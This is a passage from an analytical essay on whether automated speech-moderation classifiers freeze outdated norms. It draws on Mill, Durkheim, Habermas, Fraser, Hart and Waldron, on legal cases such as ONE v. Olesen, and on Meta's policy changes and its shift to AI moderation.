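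Social expectations may matter too. Albrecht and Spektor point out in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the effect seems to occur when people judge women's bodies but not men's. They also trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare, and it did the opposite of Levari and colleagues' students. It recognised every example of the common category but only 61 per cent of the rare one. If moderation classifiers share this tendency, retraining could make them more lenient towards borderline posts while their raters were becoming stricter. The number of removals might then hardly change, and an operator watching only that number would not notice that its raters had become stricter.

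## Why should a public sphere be able to change its prohibitions?

A classifier that keeps enforcing old judgements is a problem only if people should be able to revise those judgements. Binns and colleagues assume they should, whether the revision makes a rule stricter or looser. They observe that norms of acceptability are malleable, but that does not show that the norms should change. A forum with good rules might hope to keep them, as a chess club does.

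Philosophers, sociologists and lawyers have given several reasons why a society needs to be able to change its prohibitions. These reasons imply different requirements for someone who runs a classifier, and some support change in only one direction.

### Fallible judges

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who suppresses an opinion may be wrong about it. Most people admit that they can make mistakes, but they seldom doubt what everyone in their own party, church, class or country believes. Mill pointed out that earlier ages were just as sure of opinions that now seem absurd. He wrote that "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility", by which he meant deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling certain of the answer.

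Mill then considered the objection that governments act on fallible judgement whenever they levy taxes or go to war, so they should also be able to ban opinions they believe to be dangerous. He replied that we are entitled to act on a belief only because its critics have had every chance to refute it. People can still call a tax a mistake after the government sets it, but a government that bans criticism of a belief destroys its own grounds for confidence in that belief.

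Mill's argument applies even to the hardest case for Binns and colleagues, a community whose members agree about every training example. He denied that unanimity makes any difference, even if all mankind but one person agreed, so raters who were unanimous in 2017 could still have been wrong. But his reply to the objection gives an operator some room. A forum can remove a mild blasphemy without claiming infallibility as long as its members can argue that the phrase is harmless. It comes much closer to claiming infallibility if its classifier also removes those arguments, which can easily happen because they quote the phrase.

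Mill was defending opinions, but much of what a classifier removes, such as "you clown", contains no opinion to refute. He did consider a rule that would allow any opinion expressed temperately, but saw two problems. First, people take offence "whenever the attack is telling and powerful", so a test based on offence will catch good arguments. Second, people mostly notice bad manners on the unpopular side, while someone who abuses dissenters earns praise for honest zeal. Mill thought that if society had to choose, it had more need to discourage abuse of unbelievers than abuse of believers. Facebook's researchers reasoned in a similar way when they proposed to delete attacks on five vulnerable groups automatically, although Mill wanted no authority to restrain either side.

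### A society of saints

Émile Durkheim, in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895; new English translation 1982), also concluded that a society needs some dissent, but without appealing to rights. He defined a crime as an act that offends strong shared feelings. He argued that a society could get rid of theft only by strengthening everyone's respect for property until nobody wanted to steal. People who felt that strongly would start to punish lesser wrongs, such as dishonest contracts, as crimes. In a monastery of saints, small faults would cause the scandal that ordinary crimes cause elsewhere. Levari and colleagues' students became stricter in a similar way once clearly unethical research proposals were rare.

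Durkheim thought that if shared feelings were strong enough to prevent every offence, they would be too strong for anyone to challenge, and the society's morality would "petrify". Reformers and criminals can both exist only where shared feelings are weak enough to defy, so a society that wants reformers has to put up with some criminals. His example is Socrates, whom an Athenian court condemned to death. Durkheim considered the sentence entirely just under Athenian law, but he argued that Socrates's crime, independence of thought, helped prepare a new morality that Athens needed.

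Mill also used the trial of Socrates, but he saw the jurors as honest men who made a dreadful mistake. Durkheim's version is closer to that of a forum with an outdated classifier, which may apply a rule without error even though the rule should be dropped.

The comparison fails in one respect, because in Durkheim's theory offences stop when everybody feels strongly about them, whereas software can stop offences that hardly anybody minds. A forum's software could keep blocking a blasphemy when only 30 per cent of members still object to it, so the rule would be fixed even though opinion was not. Durkheim's argument also doesn't show how to tell a future Socrates from an ordinary offender. He added in a note that crime can be normal and still deserve our abhorrence, much as pain is useful though nobody likes it.

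### Authors of their own rules

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based the legitimacy of law on participation. People who must obey a law should also be able to see themselves as its authors, which requires that everyone the law affects could accept it after a reasoned discussion. No discussion settles this permanently, because some of the people bound by a rule were born after its adoption, and others took part in the discussion but have since learned something that changes their view. They can be the rule's authors only if they can reopen the discussion.

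Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, applies this idea to automated government. He argues that citizens need to be able to move between the roles of author and addressee, and that both roles disappear when software infers rules from data about people's behavior. The state then treats its citizens as "streams of behavioral data", and their views on the rules become irrelevant. His criticism also applies to an operator that infers its members' norms from their reports and replies, because the members would have no say in the rules even if the rules were perfectly up to date.

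Forum members are not citizens. They can leave, and the owner of a gardening forum has no duty to run it as a democracy. Habermas's argument applies more strongly to a platform so large that leaving it means losing most of one's audience.

It also matters who gets to reopen a rule. In an earlier book, Habermas had described how private persons in eighteenth-century Europe came together to discuss public matters. His ideal was a single public whose members set aside their differences in status. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that in an unequal society this ideal favours the people who already dominate. Women, workers, people of colour, and gay men and lesbians had repeatedly found it useful to form their own publics, which she called "subaltern counterpublics". There they could work out what they wanted to say without supervision, before saying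 it to everyone else. According to a chapter in *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique*, theorists of deliberative democracy now accept Fraser's picture of many competing publics.

Fraser's main example is domestic violence. Until quite recently, she wrote, most people thought it was a private matter between a small number of couples. Feminists developed a different view in their own journals, bookshops and conferences, coined terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape", and after a long argument persuaded others that the subject concerned everyone. Fraser concluded that participants have to decide the boundary between public and private themselves, since nature does not fix it, and that nobody should rule a topic out before they have argued about it.

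Her argument suggests that different forums need different moderation limits. A group in which women describe abuse cannot use the standard of a family newspaper. Binns and colleagues likewise accept that some communities may legitimately want "safe spaces" that allow speech considered offensive elsewhere or prohibit speech considered acceptable elsewhere. A classifier such as Perspective, which supplies one idea of toxicity to thousands of websites, pushes them back towards a single public.

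Fraser acknowledged that some counterpublics are explicitly anti-democratic. The argument for protecting a forum where a minority organises also applies to one where people organise against that minority. She defended the argument because having more publics generally means that more assumptions are challenged.

### Civility as part of the dispute

The American constitutional scholar Robert Post argued that public discussion depends on rules of civility, because people can deliberate only if they treat one another with some respect. But each community has its own idea of civility, and people use public discussion to argue about whose idea should prevail. A state that enforces any one community's rules about what is offensive decides that argument in advance, but if it enforces none, the discussion may become too abusive to continue.

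In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the preacher Jerry Falwell could not collect damages for the distress that a crude magazine parody had caused him. One reason was that jurors asked to judge whether a parody is "outrageous" would rely on their own tastes. Raters who judge whether a comment is offensive are in much the same position.

Post accepted that racist speech should be "immune from regulation within public discourse" (quoted in Tsesis, 2014), but only there. In *The Unfortunate Consequences of a Misguided Free Speech Principle*, Post (2024) argues that speech has no value in the abstract, only the value of the social practice to which it belongs. On this view, a teacher may silence an insult because it gets in the way of teaching, and the members of a gardening forum may do so because they came to talk about gardens. It is disputed whether a huge social network has a purpose of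 that kind or has become one of the places where people form public opinion.

### When nobody can break the rule

These arguments for letting people challenge a prohibition would apply equally if people enforced it by hand. In *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, Mulligan (2008) asked what happens when technology catches every breach, using examples such as cameras that photograph cars running red lights and programs that search the web for illegal copies of songs. Günther quotes her conclusion that perfect enforcement would weaken the "momentum needed to bring about changes to unjust or unwise laws".

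The argument depends on what onlookers see when people break a rule. They notice that the expected harm does not follow, or that the punishment seems cruel, and some of them change their minds and press for a change in the rule. If nobody can break the rule, its supporters never see anything that might make them doubt it.

*The Value of Breaking the Law*, from Schneier on Security, gives the example of Minnesota, which had laws against sodomy until 2001 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. If the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, hardly anyone in the state could have known a gay couple living openly together. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2010) describes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's related worry that if a forbidden act is impossible, nobody can practise civil disobedience, and Rosa Parks could never have reached the front of the bus.

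Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, compares legal systems with species, which need variation in order to adapt, and points to blasphemy laws as an example. Many Western countries stopped enforcing these laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and a good number, including Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, have since repealed them. The years without prosecutions let the public see what life without the law was like, which the users of a forum cannot do if its classifier deletes every blasphemy.

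Mulligan's argument is stronger for speech than for most other conduct. A driver can obey a speed limit while arguing in the newspaper that it is too low. But when someone who thinks a reclaimed insult is harmless wants to show how friends use it, the classifier deletes the example. They can still describe the friendly use, but a description is a poor substitute for hearing it.

Real classifiers, however, enforce rules imperfectly. The Wikipedia model missed many attacks, and members of a forum can usually see its forbidden phrases elsewhere. Perfect enforcement also does no harm when the rule is right. Jonathan Zittrain, who shares Lessig's worry, asked whether we would refuse to make murder impossible if we could. Few people would, and few would want a platform to let some death threats through so that the public can reconsider the ban.

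Custers's remedy is to leave some breaches unpunished and keep a person involved in enforcement, but he gives too little weight to the risk of favoritism. Whoever decides which breaches to overlook will tend to overlook those of people they like, so the room for dissent may go to those who need it least.

### A magazine in the post

In 1954 the postmaster of Los Angeles, Otto Olesen, refused to deliver the October issue of *ONE*, an early American magazine for gay readers, under a federal law that banned obscene matter from the mail. The issue contained a short story about a young woman who chooses a female lover, a satirical poem about homosexuality and the British aristocracy, and an advertisement for a Swiss magazine. The publisher sued and lost, first before a district judge and then, in February 1957, before a federal appeals court, which reasoned that the great majority sets a society's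 standards and that a minority's more tolerant view does not count.

On 13 January 1958 the Supreme Court reversed that decision without hearing argument, and explained itself only by citing *Roth v. United States*, decided the previous June. In *Roth* the Court had defined obscenity by asking whether the average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the material as a whole appealed to a lewd interest in sex. The word "contemporary" ties the test to the time of the decision, not to the time when Congress passed the law.

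If the Post Office had used a classifier trained on its own earlier decisions, the program would have classed sympathetic stories about lesbians as obscene, as postal officials did, and could have stopped every issue. In fact officials enforced the ban unevenly. They had held up an issue in 1953 and then released it, and they let most others through, so the magazine had readers and an income. The publisher also had a rejected issue to put before the judges and a named official to sue. A writer whose post is removed by a classifier seconds after she submits it may have none of these.

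The Court did not say that social norms had changed, and it may simply have thought that the Post Office had applied the law wrongly. Sex between men was still a crime in every state in 1958. The prohibition ended before most Americans had changed their minds about homosexuality, which left the magazine free to help change them.

### A word in the headlines

In February 1942 the *San Francisco Examiner* ran a front-page headline saying that the "ouster of all Japs" in California was near. American newspapers used the word throughout the Second World War, in news reports as well as opinion columns. Today an editor would refuse it, except in a quotation or a report about the word itself. The Japanese American Citizens League, a civil rights organisation, campaigned against it. Its newspaper, the *Pacific Citizen*, is a good example of what Fraser meant by a counterpublic.

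Even a polite word can become unacceptable. In 1930 *The New York Times* agreed to print "Negro" with a capital N, which black leaders had demanded as a mark of respect. Newspapers began replacing the word with "black" in the late 1960s, and a reader who saw it in a news report today would probably be offended. A classifier trained on the respectful usage of 1930 would have been badly out of date by 1980.

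Durkheim wrote that as respect for the individual grew, violence became rarer and the law began to punish acts it had once ignored, including insults and slander. New norms may also need new vocabulary. Eric Heinze, a legal scholar, traces the legal term "hate speech" to a wave of writing that followed racist incidents on American campuses in the 1980s.

Mulligan's argument does not apply to the wartime headlines, because the conduct that people came to reject was on the front page. The danger in such cases is that a classifier will silence the people who object. In 1942 most readers would probably have called the headline ordinary and thought a Japanese American who called the editor a bigot very rude. A classifier trained on their judgements would have approved the headline and flagged the complaint. Mill saw this bias in rules about good manners, and something similar happened when Meta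 applied its hate speech rules to remove posts that denounced violence against women.

An operator that wants its rules to be able to change therefore has to let people see some of the speech it forbids, so that they can learn when a rule is too strict. It also has to let people hurt by permitted speech complain, even angrily, so that others can learn when a rule is too lax.

### Able to change, or following the majority

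Mill would have objected to an operator polling its members often and adopting whatever most of them think. He considered the suppression of opinion "as noxious, or more noxious, when exerted in accordance with public opinion" as when it defies it. The appeals judges who ruled against *ONE* followed what they took to be the majority's view.

Following the majority can even make a rule harder to change. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, 100 of whom belong to a minority that other members joke about. All 100 find the jokes offensive, and so do 350 of the other 900, so 45 per cent of members object. The forum follows the majority and leaves the jokes up. If 60 members of the minority then leave in disgust, 390 of the remaining 940 members object, or about 41 per cent.

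| | Before anyone leaves | After 60 leave |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 940 |
| Members who object | 450 | 390 |
| Objectors needed for a majority | 501 | 471 |
| Members still to persuade | 51 | 81 |

Nobody has become more tolerant of the jokes, but fewer objectors remain, and they now have 30 more people to persuade. In a monthly poll, this would look like a small shift in the forum's norms.

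According to Elkin-Koren and Perel's *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), a public sphere needs more than a count of opinions to be able to change its speech norms. People must be able to object to a norm and keep criticising it, and public discussion must be open and inclusive enough to reveal which norms are controversial. Objectors also need some common ground on which others will hear and answer them. Elkin-Koren and Perel think law provides this through courts and legislatures.

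Elkin-Koren and Perel give the example of Manny Marotta, a history graduate who ran accounts that reported the news of a hundred years earlier as if it had just happened. In July 2021 he posted that Adolf Hitler had been elected leader of his party, with a photograph. Instagram removed the post automatically and rejected his appeal, saying it related to "violence or dangerous organizations". Elkin-Koren and Perel think the removal was probably a mistake, but they mainly object that it started no public discussion. Nobody had to weigh the post's historical value against the risk of spreading propaganda, so there was no reasoning to support or attack.

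By this standard, a forum that retrains its classifier every month without telling anyone is less able to change its rules than one that changes them every ten years after an open debate.

### Lasting assurance

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the most serious reason for wanting some prohibitions to last. His book *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) opens with a Muslim father out walking with his two young children when they see a sign telling people not to serve Muslims or let them in. Waldron argues that people in a decent society need to be able to go about their lives confident that others accept them as equals. Hateful signs and leaflets damage that confidence and show other bigots that they are not alone. A law against such material helps to protect that confidence.

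People cannot be confident of their standing in society if it comes up for decision every year. Waldron thinks that some debates are over for practical purposes, such as whether some races are inferior to others, and that a society may act on the answer without inviting opponents to keep reopening the question. Mill would call this an assumption of infallibility. Post would add that a racist who may not speak has less reason to accept the laws that result, including the laws against discrimination. Waldron can reply that the targets of racist speech cannot take part as equals either if they must defend their right to be there each time they speak.

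Waldron defends laws against attacks on people's standing, but not against offence to their feelings. Believers can lose an argument about their religion, and even see others mock it, without losing their place in society. Lasting assurance therefore gives a forum a reason to keep a rule against contempt for Muslims, but not a rule against mild blasphemy. An offensive-speech classifier that gives both kinds of post a single score cannot make this distinction.

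Even where Waldron is right, a rule can be hard to change and still be open to argument. Many countries protect basic rights in constitutions that an ordinary majority cannot amend, but citizens may still campaign to amend them. Such protection is seldom permanent, and Custers cites an estimate that written constitutions last about 17 years on average. A forum could similarly require a large majority and a long public debate before it relaxed its rule against racial contempt. Its members would then know what they had protected and why. If rules instead last because nobody has paid for new labels, the rule against mild blasphemy is as hard to change as the rule against racial contempt, though nobody decided that it should be.

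Norms can also change for the worse, and then an outdated classifier may do some good. If the members of a forum come to find contempt for a minority amusing, a program trained on their earlier judgements will keep removing it. Custers concedes that evolution does not mean improvement, since it favours whatever suits the circumstances. Binns and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, although their word "healthy" implies that some changes would be unhealthy. When Meta relaxed its hate speech policy in 2025, people disagreed about whether the change was a correction or a decline.

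We need a standard to tell improvement from decline, and one possible standard is based only on how the change came about. Following Mill, Habermas and Fraser, we could trust a change more if the people it affects were present, could speak freely and received an answer. The forum that kept its jokes after 60 members of the minority had left would fail this test, and so would one whose classifier had deleted their complaints. But a community could hear everyone fairly and still decide to permit contempt. Calling that decision a decline requires a view about what people owe one another, such as Waldron's, and those who reject that view will not accept the judgment as neutral.

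## Are human moderators and courts any more neutral or easier to change?

If a forum replaced its classifier with ten volunteers and a rulebook, most of Binns and colleagues' argument would still apply. The volunteers would have to decide what to do with every disputed post, and any decision would go against some members. The paper's second claim would also apply, because rulebooks and courts hold future speech to past judgements too. A rulebook records what its writers thought at the time, and courts generally follow earlier decisions in similar cases.

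The argument that a classifier cannot be neutral applies to every way of moderating speech, so an operator cannot defend either its software or its staff by calling them neutral. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other. An operator choosing between them needs to know what automation changes.

Human moderators are less consistent than a classifier, like the raters who contradicted themselves when they saw a comment twice. Elkin-Koren and Perel list accusations of political bias among human reviewers as one of the pressures that pushed platforms towards automation. The work also harms the people who do it. Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators who said that reviewing posts had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. But when the Covid-19 pandemic kept moderators at home, platforms that relied more on software wrongly removed more legitimate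 posts and also missed more forbidden ones, according to a Congressional Research Service report.

### What a court does with a disputed rule

Elkin-Koren and Perel compare automated filters mainly with courts. Instagram automatically removed Manny Marotta's "100 Years Ago" post about Hitler. If judges had decided the case instead, two courts might have weighed the post's historical value against its risks differently. People who disliked the result could have criticised the judges' reasoning or pressed their representatives to change the law.

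They trace this openness partly to the language of law. Lawmakers often choose vague words such as "reasonable" or "fair" so that people who disagree about particular cases can still agree on a law and argue about its meaning later. Institutions then interpret the same words differently. St. Paul, Minnesota, once made it an offence to display a symbol, such as a burning cross, that was likely to arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. When prosecutors used the ordinance against someone who had burned a cross on a black family's lawn, Minnesota's supreme court upheld it by reading it to cover only "fighting words", which the constitution does not protect. In 1992 the US Supreme Court struck the ordinance down, because even within that category the government may not punish some messages while allowing others. Both courts published their reasons, so anyone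 can still argue that one of them was wrong.

A judge applies a definition to the facts to reach a verdict, whereas machine learning starts with facts and verdicts and produces a rule, which nobody has to write down. The operator decides beforehand how to trade off, for example, free speech against safety, and the program applies that decision to every post.

Elkin-Koren and Perel's clearest example is YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with a database of copyrighted works. It flagged a video, posted by a law professor at New York University, in which a panel of experts explained how to tell whether one song copies another. The panel had played more of a song than the program allows. A court would have considered why the panel played it, and American copyright law generally permits such use in teaching. YouTube handled 99 per cent of its copyright actions through Content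 ID in the first half of 2021, so the company in effect makes the rules, decides whether a video breaks them and enforces its decision.

The comparison overstates the advantages of courts. After the Los Angeles postmaster refused to deliver the magazine *ONE*, its publisher waited more than three years for a ruling that gave no reasons beyond a citation. Different readings of a law can coexist only until a higher court chooses between them. Hardly any removed posts come before a judge, whether a person or a classifier removed them. Elkin-Koren and Perel themselves think ordinary legal procedures would be futile at the scale of a platform, and propose building disagreement into the software instead. For most users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is a contractor reviewing a queue of posts, who does not publish reasons either.

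Their point about the unwritten rule is stronger. A contractor at least works from written rules that the platform can publish, and users can then argue that the rules are wrong or that the contractor misread them. With a trained classifier, users can see only which posts disappear.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Judges need room to interpret because nobody can write a rule that settles every case. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule could not have foreseen every case. They had thought about traffic but had never weighed the quiet of the park against the pleasure of children with toy cars, so somebody has to make that choice when a child brings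 one to the park.

Hart saw that lawmakers could avoid the choice by permanently fixing the meaning of "vehicle". Everyone would then know what the rule covered, but the lawmakers would be "blindly prejudging" cases they had never imagined. An offensive-speech classifier prejudges unfamiliar kinds of posts in the same way. It scores each one like any other post, and the threshold turns the score into a verdict, although nobody has considered what the rule should mean there. A volunteer moderator might notice that the post is unusual and ask the other moderators.

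The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt raises a similar worry in *Code-Driven Law: Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past* (2020). Written law leaves room for argument when somebody applies it, but people who turn a law into code have to settle its meaning in advance, which freezes the future. Programs that learn from earlier decisions scale the past by extending those decisions to a huge number of new cases.

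Rules written by people can be as rigid as a classifier. For years Meta removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" to refer to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it treated the word as praise. "Shaheed" is often translated as "martyr", but speakers also use it for people who die in accidents, as victims of crime or while serving their country. In a March 2024 opinion, the Oversight Board said the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. The Board recommended ending the blanket ban and removing such posts only if they broke another part of the policy or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon.

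A list of forbidden words would have made much the same mistakes as Meta's policy, so the rigidity came from the rule rather than from machine learning. The policy also took a long time to correct. Meta began to reconsider it in 2020 but could not agree on a change, asked the Board for advice in 2023 and accepted its main recommendation in July 2024. Still, anyone could read the Board's opinion and see what Meta had assumed about the word and why the Board thought the assumption was wrong.

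### Facebook's rule, from 50 words to 1,300

Facebook's hate speech policy shows how much a platform's written rules can change. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the policy since 2011. In the first, which was about 50 words long, Facebook asked users to respect each other and treated singling out individuals for their race, religion, sex or other listed characteristics as a serious violation. The section had grown to about 300 words by May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024.

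The longer policy replaced a general idea with definitions, examples and exceptions. It defines "slur" and lists the animals to which users may not compare particular groups. It also allows people to use a slur about themselves or quote one to condemn it, as long as their intention is clear. Some of the added text came from internal guidelines that moderators were already following, which Facebook made public in April 2018. Other changes followed public pressure, new laws and advice from the Oversight Board. After a case from Colombia, for example, the company agreed to publish examples from its list of banned slurs.

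In January 2025 Meta cut the section to roughly 1,300 words, deleting several terms and adding or widening exceptions. The new text allows people to argue that only one sex should have access to certain bathrooms, schools, or military, police and teaching jobs. It also allows insulting language in discussions of political or religious topics such as transgender rights, immigration and homosexuality, and cursing at a gender after a romantic break-up.

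Joel Kaplan, who had helped to reject most of the 2020 plan to give some groups more protection, was by then Meta's chief global affairs officer. He said the rules had become too complicated to enforce well, so the company was removing trivial posts and legitimate political debate. He also thought Meta was wrong to forbid what people could say on television or in Congress. Like the appeal to human rights law, this argument relies on an outside baseline, but a much looser one, since politicians may say almost anything in Congress, including much that a believer or an immigrant would find offensive.

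In April 2025 the Oversight Board ruled on 11 cases. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*, it allowed posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms and sport, and ruled against posts that supported riots in Britain. The Board's main objection, however, was that Meta had announced its changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without publishing any review of their effects on human rights. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, told the newspaper that no single rule could capture all the ways people use the same word, which is close to Hart's point.

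A human-written rule can be very easy for its owner to change. Meta took four years to give up its rule on "shaheed", but it announced the 2025 changes in a single day and did not need its users' agreement. The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether the people affected had a say. With a written rule, they could at least compare the old and new versions line by line and object to particular sentences. Perspective's users had no such text when Jigsaw retrained the model.

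### "Rules by the millions"

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, because it defines the offence in advance. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a police officer or judge must decide afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules are easier to predict and check, while standards work better in unusual cases but give more power to the people who apply them. Keydar and colleagues quote the legal theorist Duncan Kennedy, who wrote that the choice between them "cannot be made in a neutral fashion", since either form helps some people at the expense of others.

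Keydar and colleagues argue that Facebook's written policy has become more like rules while its enforcement has become more like a standard. A large language model may recognise that friends are using a reclaimed slur among themselves, or that "global bankers" is a coded reference to Jews, even if the policy mentions neither. It seems to take many features of a post into account at once, as a judge does when applying a standard. But a judge considers the competing values and has to defend the result, while the model relies on statistical patterns from its training. Keydar and colleagues call this "rules by the millions". The model in effect applies a vast number of tiny rules, each fitted to a narrow context, that nobody wrote or can read.

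The phrase also fits older classifiers quite well. The Wikipedia model learned which short strings of characters go with personal attacks, which amounts to a long list of tiny rules. Language models take much more of the context into account and can produce an explanation in ordinary English. Keydar and colleagues warn that such an explanation gives only the impression of explainability, because it need not describe how the model reached its verdict. A human moderator may also come up with her explanation after deciding, but her supervisor can question her about it and hold her to what she says.

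Elkin-Koren and Perel object that filters are too rigid, while Keydar and colleagues object that language models are too flexible. Both can be right, because a model may adapt to the details of each post and still apply the same hidden trade-offs everywhere. More fundamentally, both object that the text the public can read does not determine the outcome.

Keydar and colleagues studied policies and legal theory and did not test a moderation system. To illustrate a model's discretion, they use a prompt adapted from online tutorials, which tells the model to look for hate speech without defining it. A person given that instruction would have just as much discretion. Meta could instead give a model its whole policy, but experiments are needed to find out how closely models follow such a text.

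### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as many posts offering sexual services as the review teams did, and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. All the results in the announcement concerned fraud, impersonation, hijacked accounts and sexual solicitation. People disagree much less about what counts as a scam than about what counts as an offensive joke, so these results are little evidence of how well the systems would judge contested speech.

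Meta also said that people would continue to make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, and that its written rules would not change. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a June Financial Times report that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. For some kinds of content, Meta planned to raise the share to 90% by the end of 2026. Meta denied that its main motive was to save money.

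In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a "mess". According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they said the systems misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk by half, and users found it harder to reach anybody who could correct an error.

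Meta replied that in its latest tests, run since March, the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more actual violations (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*). Its statement did not break the figures down by language or type of rule, so the employees and the company could both be right, because an average can improve while decisions about satire in a less common language get worse. The employees, who spoke anonymously, have reason to dislike the new system because their colleagues are losing their jobs, and the company has its own reasons to defend it.

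Meta also told the Guardian that everyone on its platforms is "subject to the same set of rules". This answers a charge of favouritism by claiming procedural neutrality, but it doesn't address whose view of acceptable speech the rules adopt.

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs welcomed Meta's plan with reservations in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They expected benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less harm to human reviewers, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also objected to language models "effectively deciding" which speech stays up without human rights necessarily at the core of the decision, and asked Meta to publish its test results.

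The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced in October that the Board would write guidance for the whole industry, and invited public comments. The guidance will draw on the Board's early access to Meta's new system. This access is a real change, because Facebook argued in one of the Board's first cases that the Board should look only at the outcome of a decision and not at whether software had made it. But the access is confidential, so outsiders will learn only what the Board can report.

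### A mistake by whose standard?

A figure such as "13 per cent fewer mistakes" depends on which decisions the company counts as correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it lets the system act. If the 13 per cent figure comes from such tests, a mistake is a decision that differs from what those reviewers think Meta's rules require. This is a sensible way to test whether a system applies the rules, but it cannot show whether the rules are good or whether users accept them.

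An AI system can enforce the rules more accurately than moderators do and yet agree less with users. Suppose a forum still forbids a mild blasphemy that most of its members now accept. Moderators review 1,000 posts, of which 100 contain the blasphemy, and members agree with the rules about the other 900. The moderators overlook 20 of the blasphemous posts. A new AI system overlooks only five, so it flags 15 more posts that most members would accept.

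| | Human moderators | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Blasphemous posts removed | 80 | 95 |
| Blasphemous posts left up | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions on the other 900 posts | 80 | 82 |
| Mistakes by the written rules | 100 | 87 |
| Mistakes by members' views | 160 | 177 |

The AI system makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes than the moderators when judged by the written rules, but 11 per cent more when judged by members' views, because the moderators' carelessness had protected members from an outdated rule. These numbers are invented, and the result could be different. If members still supported the rule, the system would make fewer mistakes on both measures.

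The standard also changes when the company changes its rules. After January 2025, it became a mistake to remove some posts about immigration or gender that the rules had previously banned. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook then took action on 3.4 million posts for hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018.

Removing less content reduces the number of wrongful removals even if judgement does not improve. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company removed less than 1 per cent of all content, more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook were correct, and less than 0.1 per cent of all content was wrongly removed. The last figure follows from the other two, since a tenth of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. If Meta had removed half as much with the same error rate, that figure would have halved.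 Social Media Today made the same objection to Meta's claim of progress.

Even expert reviewers do not always label content consistently over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to increase in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.09–0.11 per cent. The company attributes this to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples behind the estimate. The report also says that Meta has started using AI to help measure how common violations are. If AI systems both remove posts and help estimate how many violations remain, the statistics could completely miss misreadings that the systems share.

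Automated systems also learn directly from past human decisions. According to heise online, Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals. Some of those decisions may follow rules that Meta dropped in 2025, and a model would learn from them too unless someone removed them.

### Differences of kind and degree

Classifiers differ from human moderators mostly in degree, and most clearly in scale. Suppose 60 of a forum's 100 moderators would remove a certain kind of joke and the other 40 would leave it up. If members post 1,000 such jokes and each goes to a random moderator, about 600 are removed and 400 stay up, where members can read and argue about them. A classifier trained on the moderators' majority vote removes all 1,000. This is fairer to the people who post the jokes, because the outcome no longer depends on which moderator sees a joke, but the minority's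 judgement no longer has any effect. An operator could prevent this by running several classifiers with different standards. It could also produce the same uniformity without software, by training its moderators until they all agreed.

Speed makes a bigger difference when a program removes a post before anyone has read it, because nobody can then defend it. Newspaper editors have always rejected readers' letters before publication, but an editor reads a few hundred letters, and the writer can send a rejected letter to another paper. A program on a large platform removes posts by millions of people who have few other ways to reach the same audience.

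Local variation in speech rules depends mostly on what the people running the system want. Under American obscenity law, jurors apply community standards and the test refers to state law, so a film may be obscene in one state and lawful in another. A platform could likewise give each community its own classifier labels and threshold. Facebook's reviewers have worked for years from one set of Community Standards for most of the world, so human moderation does not guarantee local variation.

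A court's reasons differ in kind from a classifier's output because they bind other people. Later litigants can quote them, and other judges have to follow them or explain why the new case is different. Neither a contractor's click on "remove" nor a language model's paragraph of explanation binds anyone in this way, so the difference is between courts and platforms rather than between people and software. A platform could narrow it by publishing reasoned decisions on disputed cases and applying them to later ones, whether people or software handle the other cases.

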